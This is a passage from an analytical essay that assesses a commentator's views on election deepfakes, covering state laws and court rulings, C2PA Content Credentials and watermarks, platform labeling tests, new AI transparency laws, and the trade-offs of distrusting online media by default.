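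If politicians protect a tool because it works for them, as Palmer argues, one would not expect more than half of the country's legislatures to have voted to restrict it. Legislators may pass such laws readily because they don't expect anyone to enforce them, and prosecutions have in fact been rare. Incumbents also have a motive to restrict deepfakes, since a challenger's deepfake would hurt them.

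The laws had little visible effect on the surge in AI-made ads in 2026, and the Texas statute helps to explain why. It applies only in the 30 days before an election, and the Republican committee released its deepfake of James Talarico in March, about eight months before the general election, so even strict prosecutors could not have used it. The statute also covers only videos made to deceive, and that intent is hard to prove when a video carries a label, however tiny.

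California tried to go further in 2024. The Harris video that prompted Palmer's July newsletter also led Governor Gavin Newsom to promise a law against such manipulation. That September he signed several bills, including AB 2655, the Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act. In *California vs. AI*, Palmer said he had read the act and that it required disclosure of AI in political ads and campaign materials and banned distributing deceptive media about candidates.

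Palmer misdescribes AB 2655, apparently because he merged it with two other bills. AB 2655 required online platforms with at least a million users in California to block certain deceptive election content in the months around a vote, label other such content and give Californians a way to report it. The disclosure rule for campaign ads was in AB 2355, and the ban on distributing deceptive media was in AB 2839.

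Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris video, sued over AB 2655 and AB 2839, and X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee also brought challenges. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez struck down AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. AB 2839 applied to the people who made and shared the content, so Mendez judged it under the First Amendment instead and struck it down later that month. He had already blocked most of it in October 2024, writing that it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel".

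Richard Painter, a law professor who was chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, predicted in *Deepfake 2024* (2023) that practical and constitutional problems would hamper bans on election deepfakes. He recommended spending on timely public education about fake recordings. He reached roughly Palmer's conclusion without assuming that anybody was corrupt or lazy. Haas, in *Regulating Deepfakes*, drew the opposite lesson from the weakness of existing laws and called for real-time monitoring, a registry and a dedicated regulator. More enforcement might have addressed Palmer's complaint, but it would not have saved the California laws, which lost in court because of what they prohibited.

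### Foreign states and free models

Palmer's February 2024 argument about the limits of domestic law has held up better. At the end of 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned a Moscow organization that it said had worked with Russian military intelligence to spread election disinformation. The Treasury said the group had built its own server to run AI tools, to avoid relying on foreign hosting companies that might cut it off. A law requiring AI vendors to refuse such customers doesn't stop them from running a model on their own server, and neither do sanctions, though sanctions can freeze money and deter partners.

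How much this matters depends on who makes the fakes. The Biden robocall came from an American using a commercial service, and American political groups paid for the AI ads of 2026 under their own names. A domestic law could reach nearly all of these people and groups, if there were one that the courts would uphold.

### The rules Palmer would welcome

Palmer supports some regulation. In 2023 he urged readers to advocate for it, and he called a federal bill on voter deception a step in the right direction. That year he gave his warmest support to the first version of the NO FAKES Act, a Senate proposal to give people control over digital copies of their faces and voices. In *The "No Fakes Act"*, he wrote that protection against the use of a person's name, image or voice without consent was the one AI rule he thought "everyone can agree upon".

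He was less sure the following year. In *Washington pushes for AI regulations to protect artists amid Hollywood backlash*, he wrote that a friend had cloned his voice for a joke and posted it without asking him. He didn't mind, but wondered what would have happened if he had. He asked, without answering, whether the law should adapt if everyone was going to clone voices anyway, and what the First Amendment would permit.

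Congress has acted to protect people's likenesses but has mostly left political deepfakes alone. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, covers intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made ones. Fortune (2025) called it a rare case of federal regulation of internet companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a new version of the NO FAKES Act on June 18, 2026. Three Republican senators still raised First Amendment concerns, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*. The 2023 version had exceptions for news, satire and criticism, and a campaign would surely claim similar exceptions for an attack ad.

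Palmer's incentive argument partly explains this pattern, since a ban on deepfakes of opponents would restrict campaigns in a way that a ban on fake intimate images does not. The Constitution is another reason, because a court is far more likely to protect a mocking video of a senator than a fake nude of a teenager.

By July 2025 Palmer had a different worry, that developers would face a "patchwork compliance nightmare" if each state set its own AI rules. He gave this warning in *Senate strips AI regulation ban from the big tax bill*, just after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill. That December Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and in August 2026 Fortune (2026) reported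 that Congress was still arguing over whether to override the states, with more than 250 state lawmakers opposed.

This later worry is hard to square with the earlier one, because fifty sets of AI rules should not give developers nightmares if nobody enforces them. The two views are compatible if large companies obey laws that people like Kramer ignore, which is plausible and roughly what happened after the New Hampshire calls. But in that case, a law that binds phone companies and voice-cloning services can make a fake harder to produce and deliver, even if it does not deter the person who ordered it.

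## The defences Palmer recommends: labels on media and distrust online

Labels on media put the burden on companies rather than forgers. In May 2023 Microsoft announced that it would sign the images its AI tools produced to show where they came from, and Palmer asked his readers whether that was enough. In October Adobe introduced an icon for signed media, a small pin with the letters "cr", and Palmer welcomed it.

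The icon marks a file that carries a Content Credential, a signed record of where the file came from and how it was edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops the technical standard. Its steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.

### How a Content Credential works

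Suppose a news photographer takes a picture at a polling station with a camera that supports the standard. Under the specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the process goes roughly like this:

1. The camera writes a set of statements about the picture, such as which device took it and when.
2. It runs the image through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single pixel would produce a completely different string. The camera adds the string to its statements, which ties them to this picture and no other.
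3. It signs the statements with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. A certificate from an outside authority vouches for the signer.
4. It packs the statements and the signature into a "manifest" and stores that in the image file.
5. A viewer's software later recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks up whether the certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's list.

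If the photographer crops the picture in Photoshop, the program adds a new manifest that refers to the old one, so the history grows with each edit. If someone alters the picture in a program that doesn't follow the standard, the hash no longer matches, and the viewer's software can report the mismatch but not whether the change was malicious.

Palmer was wrong to describe the system as "trustless" and to say that it uses blockchain. "Trustless" is a cryptocurrency term for a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so nobody has to rely on any one of them. People who use Content Credentials have to rely on the authority that issued the certificate and on C2PA, which decides which authorities to list. C2PA (2025) compares this to the way web browsers check the certificates of websites. A few projects store credentials on a blockchain, which may be where the idea came from, but the standard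 doesn't require or directly use one, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* explains.

A valid signature shows only who vouched for a file and that nobody has changed it since. A viewer who thinks the system is trustless may take the signature as proof that a picture is true. If someone displays an AI image on a screen and photographs it with a C2PA camera, the camera will sign the result as an ordinary photograph. A forger could use this method to get a genuine credential for a fake picture of a ballot-counting room.

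A credential is stored alongside the picture in the file, so software can delete it without changing the picture. A watermark is a signal in the picture. Google's SynthID, for example, makes small changes to an image that people don't notice but software can detect. A good watermark survives cropping and screenshots, but it usually holds little more than an identifier, and detection is statistical and sometimes wrong. Companies also keep their methods secret, because anyone who knows how a watermark works can learn to remove it.

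Some companies use both credentials and watermarks. If a website deletes the credential, software can use the watermark to find a stored copy. Google already puts credentials and SynthID watermarks on images from its Gemini model, and OpenAI has announced that it will do the same, according to IPTC.

### From the generator to the feed

When someone asks OpenAI's image generator for a picture of a huge line outside a closed polling station, the generator attaches a manifest that identifies the image as AI-made. If the person posts the image on LinkedIn, the site should show the "cr" pin, which readers can click to see which tool made the image and who owns the certificate. But LinkedIn removes the manifest from the copy it displays, so a reader who downloads that copy has no manifest to check. On a network that strips the manifest and shows no pin, people who see the original post can't check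 where the image came from either.

That reader can still check the image in other ways. If it has a watermark, a company's detection tool may find it, and since late 2025 anyone has been able to ask the Gemini app whether an image carries SynthID. Somebody may have the original file with its manifest intact. The reader can also look for other photographs of the same polling station, or ask the county whether the station closed. The missing manifest barely helps the reader judge whether the image is genuine, because most genuine photographs on social media don't show one either.

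Platforms often strip credentials from media. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters posted a video from OpenAI's Sora app on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description viewers had to click to see.

Larger tests gave somewhat better results. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, put 516 AI-made posts on five networks that month, and the networks correctly labeled 169 of them, about a third. It repeated the test in the spring of 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest now labeled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105. Instagram's owner, Meta, did not seem to be adding credentials to images from its own AI site, even though it helps run C2PA.

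The networks probably perform worse against propaganda than these rates suggest. Indicator used tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and wasn't trying to hide anything, whereas a forger can choose a tool that adds no marks. X, where Elon Musk shared the fake Harris ad in 2024, isn't part of the effort. Twitter belonged to the coalition until Musk bought it.

Labeling only some fakes may also mislead people. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that putting fact-check warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false ones seem more accurate. AI labels could well have the same effect on a network that catches only a third of the fakes.

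More media now starts out with a credential. Leica, Nikon, Canon and Sony sell cameras that can sign pictures, Google's Pixel phones support the standard, and France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast. The weak point in 2026 is display, because most people won't see the pin unless they install a browser extension or visit a site that shows it.

### The new labeling laws

Since 2023, lawmakers have made part of what Microsoft and Adobe offered voluntarily mandatory. The transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. Companies that offer AI generators must mark the output so that software can recognize it, and those with products already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus* (2026). With some exceptions, organizations must also label any deepfakes they publish and any AI-written text on matters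 of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The labeling duty does not cover people who make deepfakes in a purely personal capacity, which leaves out many who post political fakes.

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2. It required makers of AI generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and to offer the public a free tool for detecting it, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The state can seek $5,000 a day for each violation. On September 30 California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. It removed the million-user threshold and rewrote many of the duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*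 (2026).

The act as it stood in August did not apply to text, so it would have done nothing about the AI-written messages that worried Palmer most.

The requirement most relevant to voters starts on January 1, 2027, two months after the midterms. Large platforms in California must then detect provenance records, show users whether a record identifies something as AI-made, and not knowingly strip the record if they can technically avoid it (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026). *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office, presented the act as a response to threats to the 2026 election, but during that campaign platforms were still free to do what the Post and Indicator had caught them doing.

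Palmer would probably doubt that anyone will enforce these duties, but a journalist with 200 test images can at least check whether a platform complies.

### Default to distrust

Palmer's best-known defense is to distrust online content by default, which requires nothing from companies or lawmakers. He made the case for it in April 2023 in "Default to Distrust: A New Paradigm for Engaging with Generative AI Models". He argued that people trust by default but must do the opposite online, because AI output now passes for human work. By early 2024 he was applying the rule to scam ads with cloned celebrities, calling it "our only defense" in *Celebrity AI Scams Soar*. The ads had drawn nearly 200 million views on YouTube before the company deleted them.

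The essay listed eight strategies, which amount to checking claims before accepting them, learning about the technology, using detection software, and asking for labels and regulation. Palmer's phrase "only defense" is therefore an exaggeration even by his own account, since other people have to provide the labels and regulation.

His premise about trust has good support. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in *Duped* that people presume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. But he also thinks this usually serves them well, because most of what people tell each other is honest. So whether convincing fakes should lead people to reverse this habit depends on how common the fakes are and how well people can tell them from the rest.

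People are bad at telling deepfakes from real media by eye and ear, and not only in the experiments Hany Farid cited. Alexander Diel and colleagues, in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (2024), pooled the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of about 56%, which they could not distinguish from guessing. Training, software support and similar help raised it to about 65%. Learning to spot deepfakes therefore helps, but not enough to settle whether a particular clip is real.

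Detection software does better in the laboratory than on real political material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested leading open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors' scores on video were about half their scores on older tests. Commercial detectors did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. General chatbots are a poor substitute. The Decoder reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked several of them about Sora videos, and that ChatGPT failed to recognise 92% of those without a visible watermark as AI-generated.

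When fakes are rare, even a good detector can give more false warnings than correct ones. In a feed of 1,000 clips with 50 fakes, a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips would flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine clips, so about two thirds of its warnings would be false.

Checking the source works better, partly because it still works as fake images improve. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched historians, Stanford undergraduates and professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where a polished logo could fool them. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to find out what others said about the site, a habit known as lateral reading, and reached better conclusions in less time. For *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and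 colleagues tested six 50-minute lessons on such habits in high school government classes. Students who took the lessons improved more than those who didn't.

Telling people to search online doesn't teach them how to do it well. For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2024), Kevin Aslett and colleagues asked people to look online for evidence about recent news articles, some of them false. They report that searching made people more likely to believe the false ones, by about 19% in one experiment. The effect was strongest among people whose searches returned unreliable sites. Someone who pastes a false headline into a search engine may mostly find other sites that repeat it.

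### What distrust costs

A person who defaults to distrust will sometimes reject things that are true. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested this in *Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022) by warning some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not help people identify the manipulated videos, but it made them more inclined to think that real ones were fake. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (2020), Katherine Clayton and colleagues similarly found that a general warning about misleading articles lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones.

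Whether such a warning helps depends on how much of what people see is fake. Suppose a fraction *f* of the items someone sees are fake, and the warning lowers belief in fake items by *a* percentage points and belief in genuine items by *b*. The warning prevents more mistakes than it causes only if *f* × *a* is greater than (1 − *f*) × *b*. In a feed where 5% of items are fake, *a* has to be more than 19 times *b*. If the warning lowers belief in everything equally, more than half the items have to be fake for it to help.

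If half of widely viewed internet content is fake, as Farid estimates, Palmer's rule would prevent as many mistakes as it caused across the internet as a whole. For someone who mostly reads established news outlets, the rule would do more harm than good. But this calculation treats all mistakes alike, and believing a false message about how to vote may be much worse than doubting a true story about a rally.

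General distrust also helps politicians who want to deny real evidence. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, measured it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal, and some then saw a statement from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation. The false denial won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, and it worked better than apologizing or staying silent, but it had little effect on people who had watched a video of the scandal.

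The result for video is reassuring, but the researchers ran these experiments before anyone could make convincing video from a typed sentence. Politicians have kept trying the tactic. In August 2024 Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to fake the crowd at her Detroit airport rally, which thousands of people attended and news organizations filmed.

Content Credentials could help here, since a signed photograph of the crowd would be harder to dismiss, but they could also make the problem worse for anyone without a signature. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to suggest that content may not be trustworthy. But the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts advised in *Content Credentials* (2025) that a missing record should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people leave it out for reasons such as privacy. A bystander who films a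 candidate on an old phone has no credential, so the candidate could more easily dismiss the video if the public expected one.

Palmer could fairly reply to much of this that he asks people to verify as well as doubt, and the warnings in these experiments mostly gave participants nothing to verify with. His advice is sound for people who do both. Someone who doubted the Detroit photograph and then looked for other footage would have found it within minutes.

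But Palmer admits that most people lack the discipline. Doubting a claim takes no effort, while checking it takes time and some skill, so people who hear the slogan may well doubt without checking. And if people believe whatever they want, as he also says, they will mostly check the claims they dislike. A narrower rule would probably serve voters better. They would be suspicious of a startling clip from an unfamiliar source, above all when it urges them to send money or stay home, and otherwise rely on outlets with a record of correcting their mistakes.

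Palmer also tells people to silence unknown callers and report spam texts. Silencing unknown callers doesn't require constant discipline, because a voter turns on the setting once and never has to judge whether a voice is real. On a mobile phone with that setting, the fake Biden call would not have rung unless the owner had saved the number it displayed. The recording could still have reached voicemail, and the setting doesn't protect people who answer a landline.
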